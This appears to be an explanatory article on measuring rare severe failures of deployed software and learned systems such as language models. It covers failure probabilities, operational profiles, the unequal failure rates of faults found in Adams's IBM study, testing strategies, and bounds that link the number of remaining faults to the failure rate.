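# Rare Severe Failures of Deployed Learned Systems: Failure Rates and Counts of Known Flaws

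## Faults, failures and failure rates

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots and much of the software that steers driverless cars. Companies release these systems knowing that they still go wrong. Developers list the flaws they find and work through them, but users and the people a system can hurt have more reason to care how often it fails and how badly. The number of known flaws can change without changing how often the system fails, and vice versa.

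Engineers faced this problem in ordinary software long before anyone deployed a language model. In *Software Reliability Theory*, Lyu (2002) traces the first statistical models of software failure to the early 1970s, and the vocabulary that developed around them is still useful.

### Faults and failures

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what is required of it. A fault is a condition in the system that makes it fail on some inputs; "defect" and "flaw" mean the same here. A known flaw is a fault that someone has observed and recorded, whether or not anyone has since fixed it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the field's standard taxonomy, calls a fault dormant until it puts some part of the system into a wrong state, and active once it does. Many wrong states never reach the user, so a program can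 carry a fault for its whole working life without failing because of it.

The set of inputs on which a given fault causes failure is its failure region. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, instead define the region as the set of failing inputs that one change to the program fixes. They prefer this definition because faults are hard to pin down. A programmer sees a failure, edits the code until the failure stops, and identifies the fault by that edit. Many other edits would also have worked, and some of them would have fixed more inputs or fewer. Two teams debugging the same program may therefore list different faults, so the count depends partly on who does the debugging. The full set of failing inputs doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the program and on what people require of it.

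Failures also differ in how much harm they cause. A severe failure is one whose harm is large or irreversible, by a criterion stated in advance. If the criterion is not set in advance, anyone who dislikes the count can change which failures qualify as severe after the event.

When severity matters, safety and security have to be considered alongside reliability, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the three. Reliability is the ability to keep providing the required service without failure, for a stated time or amount of use, under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. Security is the protection of a system and its assets against threats, including deliberate attack. A chatbot that refuses every request is useless and therefore unreliable, but it may still be quite safe.

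### The operational profile and the probability of failure on demand

How often a fault causes failure depends on how often its failure region comes up. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Given a profile, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the next input drawn from it causes a failure:

pfd = Σ P(x) · F(x)

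The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability of input x under the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Zhao takes the term from the industrial standard IEC 61508, where the failures are dangerous failures of a safety function. The same arithmetic works for any class of failure, with F(x) set to 1 when a failure of that class occurs.

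Suppose a program that calculates drug doses has three faults. When a patient weighs less than one kilogram, it misplaces a decimal point and returns ten times the right dose. When staff enter a weight in pounds, it stops with an error message. For two drugs with similar names, a request for one returns the dose for the other. No input triggers more than one fault. A family clinic and a hospital ward for premature babies both run this program.

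| Fault | Inputs in its failure region | Share of the clinic's inputs | Share of the ward's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal point | Weight under 1 kg | 0 | 0.0300 |
| Pounds | Weight entered in pounds | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Drug names | Requests for the confused drug | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| **Probability of failure on demand** | | **0.0025** | **0.0305** |

Inputs outside the three regions add nothing to the sum, so the pfd is the total probability of the regions. (If the regions overlapped, the shared inputs would count only once, and the pfd would be smaller than the column total.) On average, one calculation in 400 fails at the clinic and one in 33 fails on the ward. The ward's pfd is twelve times the clinic's, although both run the same code with the same three faults.

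Suppose the hospital decides in advance that a wrong dose is severe and an error message is not. F(x) then becomes 0 for weights in pounds. The clinic's probability of a severe failure drops to 0.0005, a fifth of its former total, while the ward's falls only slightly, to 0.0304. Now suppose a maintenance team finds that one rewrite of the weight-reading code would fix both the decimal-point fault and the pounds fault, and so records them as a single flaw. The list goes from three entries to two, but neither user's pfd changes because the program is still the same.

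A pfd is a probability per input, so calculating the expected number of failures also requires the exposure, the total amount of use over which failures can occur. If the clinic makes 400 calculations a day and the ward 40, the clinic should expect one failure a day and the ward about 1.2, even though the ward's pfd is about 12 times as high. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a conversation.

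The right measure of failure depends on what a system does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend the probability of failure per demand for equipment that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, and a failure rate for equipment in continuous control of a dangerous process. Safety-related failures of flight-control electronics are most likely during take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. For language models, one can count failures per response, per task or per conversation, so anyone comparing two published figures has to check the unit first. A model that fails on one response in 1,000 will fail at least once in about 2% of twenty-response conversations, if the failures are independent.

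### Why a program that never wears out has a failure rate

Failure rates are a natural way to describe hardware. Two bearings made to the same drawing differ slightly in metal and finish, and both degrade under heat, load and friction, so one can last years longer than the other. A failure rate describes the spread in lifetimes across many bearings.

None of this applies to a program, because its copies are identical and do not wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe software as pure design, so its failures always come from design faults, which in turn come from human mistakes. If a deterministic program fails once on a particular input, it will fail on that input whenever its internal state and timing are the same, until someone removes the fault. Engineers call such failures systematic to distinguish them from the random failures of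 hardware, and newcomers reasonably ask how probability applies to them.

Littlewood and Strigini answer that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures will occur. Nobody can predict exactly which inputs a system will receive. Nobody knows which untried inputs would cause failures either, because a developer who knew would fix the faults responsible. Failures are therefore unpredictable to the assessor, and probability is the right way to describe them.

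These two kinds of ignorance affect different parts of the formula. Uncertainty about the next input makes the answer a probability. Even someone who could list every failing input of the dose calculator would still have to give the clinic a probability, 0.0025. Ignorance of the faults makes that figure itself uncertain. F(x) has a definite value for every x, but the assessor has seen only a few of those values and must estimate the sum from them.

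Failure rates are harder to estimate for digital systems than for bridges. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will carry nine, because its behaviour changes smoothly with the load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that one usually cannot infer from a program's success in one context that it will succeed in a similar one, since a single changed digit may send the program down a different path.

The important distinction is between physical wear and faulty design, and hardware can fail from either. Lyu cites the flaw in the division circuitry of Intel's Pentium processor, which became notorious in 1994, as a hardware failure that fits the software models. Rebuilding a complicated function in hardware would not remove the design faults. A program's failure rate can also rise without physical decay, either because a modification introduced a new fault or because people began to use the program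 differently. If the family clinic started to treat premature babies, its pfd would jump immediately, even though the code had not changed.

### What changes in a learned system

A learned system's behaviour comes from its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. When such a model gives a wrong answer, no line of code contains the faulty rule, so a developer cannot find the fault by reading the code. In practice, a flaw in a language model is better described as a failure region, a family of inputs on which the model goes wrong, than as a fault located somewhere in the program. Developers know the region from examples and rarely know its boundaries.

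The specification is also usually incomplete. Frankl and colleagues model a specification as a set of permitted input-output pairs, and a program fails when it returns an output that the set does not pair with the input. A formula can define that set for a dose calculator, but nobody can define it for a service that must answer whatever the public types. Avižienis and colleagues had already recognized that systems can fail because the specification did not adequately describe the job, and it is hard to see how a specification for a general-purpose chatbot could be adequate.

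Many learned systems also produce random outputs. A language model typically draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can bring a good answer now and a bad one a minute later. F(x) can then no longer be just 0 or 1. It gives way to q(x), the probability that the system fails when it receives x:

pfd = Σ P(x) · q(x)

One successful test therefore no longer rules out later failures on the same input. A prompt with a q of one in 1,000 passes a single trial 99.9% of the time, and even 1,000 independent trials have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

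It is also hard to define a single input. Frankl and colleagues suggest that for an interactive program the tester treat a whole sequence of exchanges, starting from a reset, as one input, and the same approach works for a conversation. This makes the space of inputs enormous, and small differences between inputs can matter a good deal. Zhao cites a 2024 experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early Meta model, by up to 76 percentage points. The model is old, and Zhao notes that the experiment did not measure how often real users type the bad formats. But the result does show why a profile that records only the topics people ask about may be too coarse. Zhao would add a second distribution for how a given group of users phrases each request.

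The failure rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In another evaluation that Zhao describes, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first test and 10% the second, about 87% of the answers would be right. With the proportions reversed, about 59% would be right.

Finally, someone or something must judge whether an output was a failure. Testers call this procedure the oracle. For the dose calculator, it can be a comparison with the correct number. For a language model, it may be a panel of people, who disagree with one another and overlook plausible mistakes, or a second model, which may favour longer answers or answers in its own style. Such errors distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If a system fails once in 10,000 outputs, and the judge catches every failure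 but also wrongly flags one acceptable output in 1,000, then in a million outputs the judge will report 100 real failures and about 1,000 false ones. The measured rate will be about eleven times the true rate. A judge that misses failures makes the measured rate too low, and neither error can be detected from the raw count alone.

### Scale and the aviation target

The expected number of failures depends on the number of uses as well as the probability of failure per use. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion per use, and people use the system a billion times a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. Some days would have none and others two or three; if the uses are independent, the chance of a week without any is below one in 1,000. A person who uses the system twenty times a day would wait about 137,000 years on average to encounter the failure, so the system can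 be flawless in nearly every user's experience even though the operator records about one failure a day.

One in a billion is also the best-known target in safety engineering. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets this target for airliners and ties the allowed probability per flight hour of a failure condition to its severity. A minor condition may have a probability of around one in 1,000. The limit is about one in 100,000 for a major condition and one in ten million for a hazardous one, which may kill a small number of people. A catastrophic condition, meaning several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, must have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less, and no single failure may cause it. The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines, and meeting them does not by itself prove that a design is acceptable.

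The figure applies to each failure condition separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it is derived from a goal of no more than one accident in ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that if 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years and just met the target, there would be roughly a 10% chance of one or more such failures among them. That figure is right if each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, or nine hours a day, for a fleet total of 100 million hours. They do not consider the requirement excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems. If all 100 conditions were exactly at their limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures in the same fleet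 would be ten. At that rate of flying, 1,000 aircraft would take 300 years to reach a billion hours, while the imagined service above reaches a billion uses every day. An hour of flight and a question to a chatbot are not equally dangerous, and not every system needs so strict a target. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2000 that some nuclear protection systems had to meet a target of only 10⁻⁴ per demand, since they act only when the plant is already in trouble.

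However, Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that the aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ excluded software faults. They thought it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers quantify the other risks, and they doubted that anyone could demonstrate such a level for a complex program. The FAA's current guidance addresses design errors in complex, highly integrated systems partly through development assurance, a disciplined process of checking requirements, designs and their implementation. This process is meant to give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors.

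## How much removing a fault lowers the failure rate

The failure probability of the dose calculator was the sum of the contributions of its three faults. Rates over time add up in the same way. If no input triggers two faults at once, a program with n faults has a total failure rate of

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

where λᵢ is the rate at which fault i causes failures under a given operational profile. A perfect repair of fault i lowers λ by λᵢ and leaves the rest of the sum alone. If faults can overlap, the sum is slightly too high, but Derek Jones explains on his software engineering blog, Shape of Code, that it remains a good approximation when each probability is very small. Two independent faults that each affect one input in 1,000 give a combined probability of 0.001999 instead of 0.002.

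If every fault caused failures at the same rate, removing half of the faults would halve the failure rate, and a developer could track that rate by counting faults. Counting becomes less reliable as the rates become more unequal.

### Adams's study of IBM software

The standard evidence comes from a 1984 paper by Ed Adams on nine of IBM's most widely used products. Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet caused them trouble. He therefore had to estimate how many failures each fix would prevent, which depended on how often each fault caused failures per year of use. According to *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020), Adams could do this because IBM charged its customers by machine usage. Most collections of fault reports include no measure of use.

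Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by the average time one user would wait between failures from a single fault. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint his figures, and these are the averages over the nine products:

| Average time between failures from one fault (years) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
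| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. A program with 1,000 faults in these proportions would fail about 8.4 times a year. Its 334 rarest faults, which each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, would together cause 0.07 of those failures, and its four most active faults would cause 2.5. Removing the 616 faults in the two rarest classes would lower the rate to 8.2 failures a year, while removing only the 14 faults in the two most active classes would lower it to 3.9.

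A rate of one failure in 5,000 years can be estimated by adding up the use of many customers. If 1,000 customers each run a product for five years, they accumulate 5,000 years of use, and a fault in the rarest class will cause about one failure among them. A supplier with enough customers will therefore hear about such a fault, even though it hardly matters to any one customer.

In each of the nine products, the rarest class held between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults. The study covers only reported faults, so it omits any that were too rare to have appeared, and the true proportion of very rare faults may be higher. The rate of a single rare fault is also very uncertain. After one failure, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about a fortieth of the point estimate to more than five times it. The classes therefore describe the faults as a group much better than they describe any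 particular fault. Cobb and Mills's version of the table does not show how severe the failures were.

The rates are also averages over IBM's customers, and a different operational profile would have produced different rates. In Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), Jones tested this effect on programs that look for incoming missiles in radar data. Other researchers had used AI coding agents to write many versions of the program and had tested them on points drawn uniformly from a square. Jones drew the points from peaked distributions instead, and the failure rates of three of the unchanged programs rose by factors of 1.9 to 3.9. Jones adds that other coding mistakes could have made the rate fall.

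Shape of Code dates Adams's data to 1975–1980, and Jones describes the data set as tiny, though one of the few public ones with usage figures. Later work supports the main finding in less detail. Shape of Code's *Extracting information from duplicate fault reports* (2025) examines 392 faults in KDE, a collection of free desktop software. Users had reported each fault again between 20 and 100 times. If every fault had the same failure rate, the average time between reports would have been about the same for each, but it varied widely. The data cover reports rather than failures, and the number of users changed over the years.

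An older experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, which the same blog describes, avoids that problem. Three developers each wrote a program to the same specification. The experimenters ran each program until it failed, fixed the fault and continued, usually until they had seen five faults. They did this 50 times in all, starting each time from the uncorrected program. Some faults typically appeared after far fewer inputs than others.

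In Zhao's example, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, or ten times as many. The figures are only illustrative, but the results follow directly from adding the faults' failure rates. A program with 900 of the rare faults would fail slightly less often than a program with a single five-year fault.

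### Diminishing returns from debugging

Unequal rates also explain why debugging pays less and less as it goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures recorded during the testing of a command and control system. After every ten failures, they used a statistical model to estimate the mean time to the next one. Some of their results are below, in units of execution time:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Test time ÷ mean time to failure |
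|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 10,089 | 375.0 | 26.9 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 90 | 29,361 | 617.3 | 47.7 |
| 110 | 49,416 | 841.6 | 58.7 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896.4 | 63.0 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The failure rate is the inverse of the mean time to failure, so the table also shows roughly how much each batch of fixes lowered the rate. The ten fixes after the 40th failure took 3,709 units of testing and lowered the rate by 0.80 failures per 1,000 units. The ten after the 120th took 17,879 units and lowered it by 0.17. The later fixes took almost five times as much testing and lowered the rate by about a fifth as much, so the reduction per unit of testing was about 23 times smaller.

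Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that faults with high failure rates tend to be found first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one lowers the failure rate less. They acknowledge that the table covers one program and one model, but report seeing the same pattern consistently in their own work.

The same process makes the number of faults fall much more slowly than the failure rate. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball show that the probability of any single fault surviving t random tests falls exponentially in t. But in a large program whose faults have a wide spread of failure rates, the total failure probability is about k/t, where k is a constant for the program. They find good agreement with Adams's data. Each failure leads to one repair, so repairs also remove faults at a rate of about k/t, and every tenfold increase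 in testing removes about 2.3 times k faults.

Suppose k is 50 and 1,000 faults remain after 1,000 tests. By the time the testers have run 100,000 tests, the probability of failure has dropped from 0.05 to 0.0005, but only about 230 faults have gone. The program fails a hundredth as often with more than three-quarters of its faults still in place. (The number of remaining faults can also put an upper limit on the failure rate, but that requires a separate argument.)

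All of this holds for inputs like those in the tests. Brady and colleagues found in their own work that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but that another tester given the "tested" program often finds important faults quite quickly.

### Debug testing and operational testing

A developer can choose which faults to look for. In debug testing, developers pick inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so that they can remove the causes. In operational testing, they draw inputs from the operational profile and record whatever failures occur. Many earlier studies compared testing methods by the chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead compared how reliable the program was after each method, once developers had repaired everything that failed.

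In their model, failure region i has two probabilities. One is qᵢ, the chance that an input in actual use falls in the region, and the other is dᵢ, the chance that a debug test does. The region escapes T independent debug tests with probability (1 − dᵢ)^T, and if it escapes it goes on contributing qᵢ to the probability of failure on demand. The expected pfd after debug testing is therefore

Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

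Operational tests follow actual use, so for them dᵢ is equal to qᵢ, and the expected pfd is

Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure, that the regions do not overlap, and that each repair removes a whole region and does no other damage. In the simplest comparison, a test takes the same effort under either method.

Operational testing does better if, for example, a program has one large region, which causes failure on one input in 100, and 99 small ones, each of which causes failure on one input in a million. Suppose a debug test has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting any given region, large or small. After 500 debug tests, the developers have removed 39 faults on average, but they have probably missed the large one, and the expected pfd has fallen only from 0.0101 to 0.0061. Five hundred operational tests would remove about one fault on average, but it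 would almost certainly be the large one, and the expected pfd would fall to 0.00016. Frankl and colleagues call this kind of situation the "debugger's nightmare" because debugging seems to go well but does almost no good.

In one of their examples, debug testing does better at first. The tester divides the possible inputs into 20 groups, each containing one failure region, and runs the same number of tests on every group. One region causes failure on one input in 1,000, and a test in its group has a 5% chance of hitting it. The other 19 regions each cause failure on one input in 10,000, but a test in the right group has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting one.

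| Tests | Expected pfd after debug testing | Expected pfd after operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

After 400 tests, debug testing has a 64% chance of having removed the large region, compared with 33% for operational testing. Debug testing therefore delivers the better program at this point, even though operational testing is more likely to have produced at least one failure. After that, debug testing can find almost nothing more, while operational testing keeps finding the small regions. Frankl and colleagues admit that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to get this result and that debug testing's early advantage is slight.

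They also worked out how a tester should divide a fixed total chance of hitting a failure among the regions. With only one test, the tester should put all of it on the region with the highest failure rate. As the number of tests grows, the best division becomes more even. Making a smaller region easier to detect than a larger one never helps.

Cobb and Mills drew a stronger conclusion from Adams's figures, calculating that testing according to expected use raises the mean time to failure 21 times as effectively as coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through a program. They assumed that coverage testing is as likely to find a fault that rarely causes failures as one that often does, and a skilled tester may do better. They were also promoting Cleanroom, a method in which programmers check their code by logical argument and separate testers run samples of expected use. Frankl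 and colleagues found the experimental evidence inconclusive on both sides, and noted that experienced developers of software such as flight controls were deeply disturbed by the idea of giving up debug testing.

Zhao considers language model benchmarks built from deliberately hard tasks to be closer to debug testing. Their results help a developer decide what to work on, but are not enough to estimate how often a particular user will see a failure.

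### What counts as one fault

These calculations treat faults as countable. Frankl and colleagues do this only to keep the model simple, since in their view "the fault" is defined by whichever edit fixed the failure. Identifying the fault is hardest when the program lacks something it needs, such as a check that nobody thought to write, because reasonable programmers will then disagree about what to add and where.

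The dose calculator's list went from three entries to two when one rewrite could fix two of the faults. According to Frankl and colleagues, a clever programmer can always find such a change, even for failures that seem unrelated. Which change the programmer makes can also depend on how the tester found the failure, because the programmer looks first at the cause the test suggests.

Counting the corrections a debugging team makes would not settle how many faults a program has, because the count would include faults the team introduced while debugging. Cobb and Mills describe the usual practice, in which a programmer who changes five places in the code records five errors. They conclude that failure, unlike error, is a precise concept.

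Real lists of known flaws also contain many entries that are not faults. Shape of Code cites one study in which 42.6% of fault reports were something else, such as requests for new features or changes to the documentation. In a study of NASA spaceflight software, 63% of the entries in the defect tracking tool were requests for changes.

How one divides the failing inputs into faults changes the distribution of failure rates but not the total. Adams's percentages are strictly percentages of the repairs that IBM's programmers chose to make. A developer who fixed only the exact cases that users report could divide a fault that causes a failure once in five years into 1,000 narrow ones, each causing a failure once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of them would lower the original fault's failure rate by a tenth.

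### Rare faults with severe consequences

The most serious objection to dismissing the 5,000-year faults is that the analysis so far counts every failure the same. One of those faults might cause a wrong dose, while the five-year fault only misprints a date. Frankl and colleagues leave severity out but note that their results also apply to any class of failures of a given severity. Brady and colleagues suggest applying their equations only to faults that could kill people or leak classified information.

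One can instead multiply each fault's rate by the harm done by one failure. A 5,000-year fault then matters as much as a five-year fault if its failures are 1,000 times as harmful. This could easily reverse the priorities that Adams's figures suggest. A count of faults is still not enough, however, because a developer has to know each fault's rate and harm. Even among severe faults, the rates may be very unequal.

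Operational testing is a poor way to find such faults. Suppose that a region causes severe failures on one input in a million. A thousand operational tests have a 0.1% chance of finding it. If a tester suspects the right part of the program, and each debug test has a 1% chance of hitting the region, 1,000 debug tests have only about a one in 23,000 chance of missing it. In the model of Frankl and colleagues, debug testing is better for a single small region whenever the chance that a debug test hits the region, times the number of debug tests, exceeds the failure rate times the number of operational tests possible on the same budget. In this example, a debug test would be worth running even if it used nearly 10,000 times as much of the budget as an operational test.

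Frankl and colleagues accept that when the failing inputs are very rare in use, debug testing offers the only hope of further improvement, but it works only if the tester's suspicions are right. A tester may find nothing, or may find failures on inputs so unlikely that the repairs are useless. Even successful debug testing cannot show by itself that the program has become extremely reliable, because the tests did not follow the operational profile.

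### Fixes that add faults

A repair can also do harm. The National Research Council, a US advisory body, warns in *Reliability Growth* (2015) that software often does not improve steadily during development, because corrections sometimes introduce new defects. Littlewood and Strigini note that most statistical models of debugging assume perfect repairs, or at least repairs that improve the program on average. In their view that is not good enough for safety-critical software, since there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make it. To be confident that a fix has added nothing, the developers seem to need a long period of running the program in which the fix causes no failure. (Retraining a model raises the same question.)

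The evidence on how often repairs introduce new faults is less clear. Brady and colleagues mention a variant of their model, credited to Adams, in which each repair removes only 0.85 of a fault on average. Cobb and Mills write that Adams traced most of the failures he examined to earlier attempts to fix something else. Both could be true if the new faults caused failures much more often than the old ones, which is plausible because nobody has yet had time to find and remove the most active new faults. But Cobb and Mills reported Adams's result secondhand, in an article arguing against debugging, so their version needs some caution.

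Even a small risk of introducing a new fault can outweigh the benefit of removing a rare one. Repairing a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average prevents 0.0002 failures a year. If the repair has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every five years, it adds an average of 0.002 failures a year, ten times as many as it prevents. The repair lowers the expected failure rate only if that chance is below one in 1,000.

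Adams had set out to solve this practical problem. He found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a small number of high-rate faults, which customers discovered early in a product's life. Once a product had been in use for some hundreds of months in total, he thought the typical customer would do better to install fixes for most of the remaining faults only after those faults caused trouble. This advice makes sense only if the customer can tolerate the first failure.

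## When the number of remaining faults limits the failure rate

Removing a minority of a program's faults can eliminate most of its failures, so the number of remaining faults is a poor estimate of the failure rate. That number can still give an upper limit on the rate, because heavy use and quick repair tend to remove the faults that cause failures most often first.

### Deriving the bound

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, begin with a single fault that causes failures at a constant rate λ. The probability that it causes none during an exposure of t is e^(−λt). They assume that its first failure leads to its removal, so this is also the probability that the fault is still there afterwards. If it is, it goes on causing failures at rate λ. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after t is therefore

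λe^(−λt)

After 1,000 years of accumulated use, three faults with different rates would contribute as follows:

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it is still there | Expected contribution (failures a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.37 | 0.00037 |
| Once in 10,000 years | 0.90 | 0.00009 |

The most active fault has almost certainly gone, and the rarest is probably still there but does little. To find the worst rate, one differentiates λe^(−λt) with respect to λ, which gives (1 − λt)e^(−λt). This is zero when λ = 1/t, and the contribution is then 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that on average, whatever its rate, so for N faults

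expected failure rate ≤ N/(et)

With 100 faults and 1,000 years of use, the limit is 100/2,718, or about 0.037 failures a year. Halving the initial number of faults or doubling the years of use would halve the limit. As in Adams's study, years of use are totaled over all users.

N is the number of faults at the start of the exposure, including unknown ones. It may be large even if the developer has fixed every known flaw.

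The bound requires less information than most older models of debugging. Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, describes one of the earliest, the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, in which every fault is equally likely to cause a failure and the failure rate is proportional to the number of faults left. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound does not require equal failure rates among faults or a record of past failures.

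However, the bound applies to an average, so a particular program can exceed it. If all 100 faults had the worst possible rate, about 37 of them would survive on average, but there would be a 2% chance that 47 or more did. The failure rate would then be at least 0.047 a year, compared with an average of 0.037.

### The assumptions

The derivation needs three assumptions. Removing one fault must leave the rates of the others unchanged. The operational profile must be stable, so that each fault's rate stays constant. Every failure must lead immediately to the correction of the fault that caused it. Bishop and Bloomfield add in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002) that the failure regions must not overlap.

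Bishop and Bloomfield argue that breaking these assumptions does limited harm in the long run. Suppose that people use a program in ten modes, each for 100 years in turn, and that a different ten of its 100 faults can appear in each mode. When users move to a new mode, their earlier use provides no evidence about the ten faults they can now meet, so the bound on the failure rate starts again from infinity. The mean time to failure would climb within each mode and drop at the start of the next. By the end of each 100 years, the bound for that mode is 10/(e × 100), or 0.037 failures a year, the same as for 100 faults and 1,000 years in a single mode.

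A faulty repair has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If a repair at 900 years introduces a new fault, only 100 years of use have tested that fault by year 1,000, so its limit is ten times that of an original fault. The difference shrinks as use continues.

Slow diagnosis has a more lasting effect on the bound. If a fault causes d failures on average before developers remove it, the bound becomes Nd/(et). With d equal to ten, the bound in the first example rises from 0.037 to 0.37 failures a year, and it stays ten times higher however long people use the program.

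### How well the bound fits the data

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with four sets of data. The cleanest came from PODS, an experiment with three versions of one program that contained 31 distinct faults between them. The testers knew the distribution of inputs and kept it constant. Most observed times between failures were longer than the bound required. One was far shorter because a correction had introduced a fault, but this barely affected later reliability.

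Two industrial data sets published by J. D. Musa, SYS1 and SS3, were less orderly. Nobody knew how many faults the programs had, so Bishop and Bloomfield estimated the totals as one and a half times the number found, which gave about 200 for SYS1 and 400 for SS3. Even when averaged over ten failures at a time, reliability varied widely and was sometimes worse than the bound allowed. They suspect that changes in how people used or tested the software caused this, but the data contain too little background to check. Over longer periods, the growth in reliability agreed reasonably well with the bound.

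The fourth data set covered Tropico-R telephone switches in the field, and the same rule gave an N of 175. The mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the bound's minimum, and it fell again after extensive use. The fall seems to have come from new switches at new sites, where different settings or call patterns could trigger faults that earlier customers had never encountered.

These comparisons test the formula's shape better than its predictive power. In each case N came from faults people had already found, but a developer who wants a forecast must estimate N before release. Bishop and Bloomfield concede in their 2002 paper that it is hard to show that such an estimate is accurate, and the bound is invalid if more than N faults turn up. The blog Shape of Code argues that reliable fault prediction is almost impossible, because fault reports depend on how many people use a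 program and how they use it, and outsiders can rarely find out either.

The bound is usually too high because it gives every fault the worst possible rate. If the faults' rates are spread evenly over R orders of magnitude, only the few faults with rates near 1/t matter at any moment, and the bound is too high by a factor of about 2.3R/e. That factor is 4.2 for five orders of magnitude and reaches ten at nearly twelve orders of magnitude. The gap can be wider very early in use, because the bound is infinite before anyone has used the program. For 1,000 faults with the spread that Adams found at IBM, the expected rate after 100 years of use is about 1.0 failures a year, compared with a bound of 3.7.

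An assessor with more information can estimate the failure rate more closely. When Bishop and Bloomfield assumed a particular family of distributions for the rates and also used the initial failure rate, their forecasts for Tropico-R, which ranged from about one failure a day to one a year, were right to within a factor of three. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they also obtain a less pessimistic bound by assuming a distribution that earlier research had suggested.

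### Total failures over a fleet's lifetime

The number of faults matters even more if the concern is the total number of failures over a system's life. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, considers a fleet that all runs the same software. After each failure, the developers have a probability p_fix of finding the fault and repairing it everywhere. A fault then causes at most 1/p_fix failures on average before it disappears, so N dangerous faults cause at most

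N/p_fix

failures over the life of the fleet. The faults' failure rates do not appear in this formula. An active fault uses up its failures early, while a rare one takes longer and may never cause any.

Bishop's example is an aircraft system with one dangerous fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours. Each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a successful repair and a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident. If the operators ground the fleet during every attempted repair, the formula gives ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the aircraft keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the formula gives 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over the fleet's 16 million hours, 0.021 accidents is a rate of 1.3 per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion if nobody repaired anything.

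In a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, Bishop (2016) adds that the argument is not sensitive to changes in the operational profile. This makes sense because a change in use affects when a fault appears more than how many failures occur before it is removed. But the system's first users bear more of the risk, and Bishop acknowledged in 2013 that regulators did not accept arguments of this kind. His figures are also estimates, and a system with ten dangerous faults instead of one would have ten times as many failures.

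### The probability that there are no faults at all

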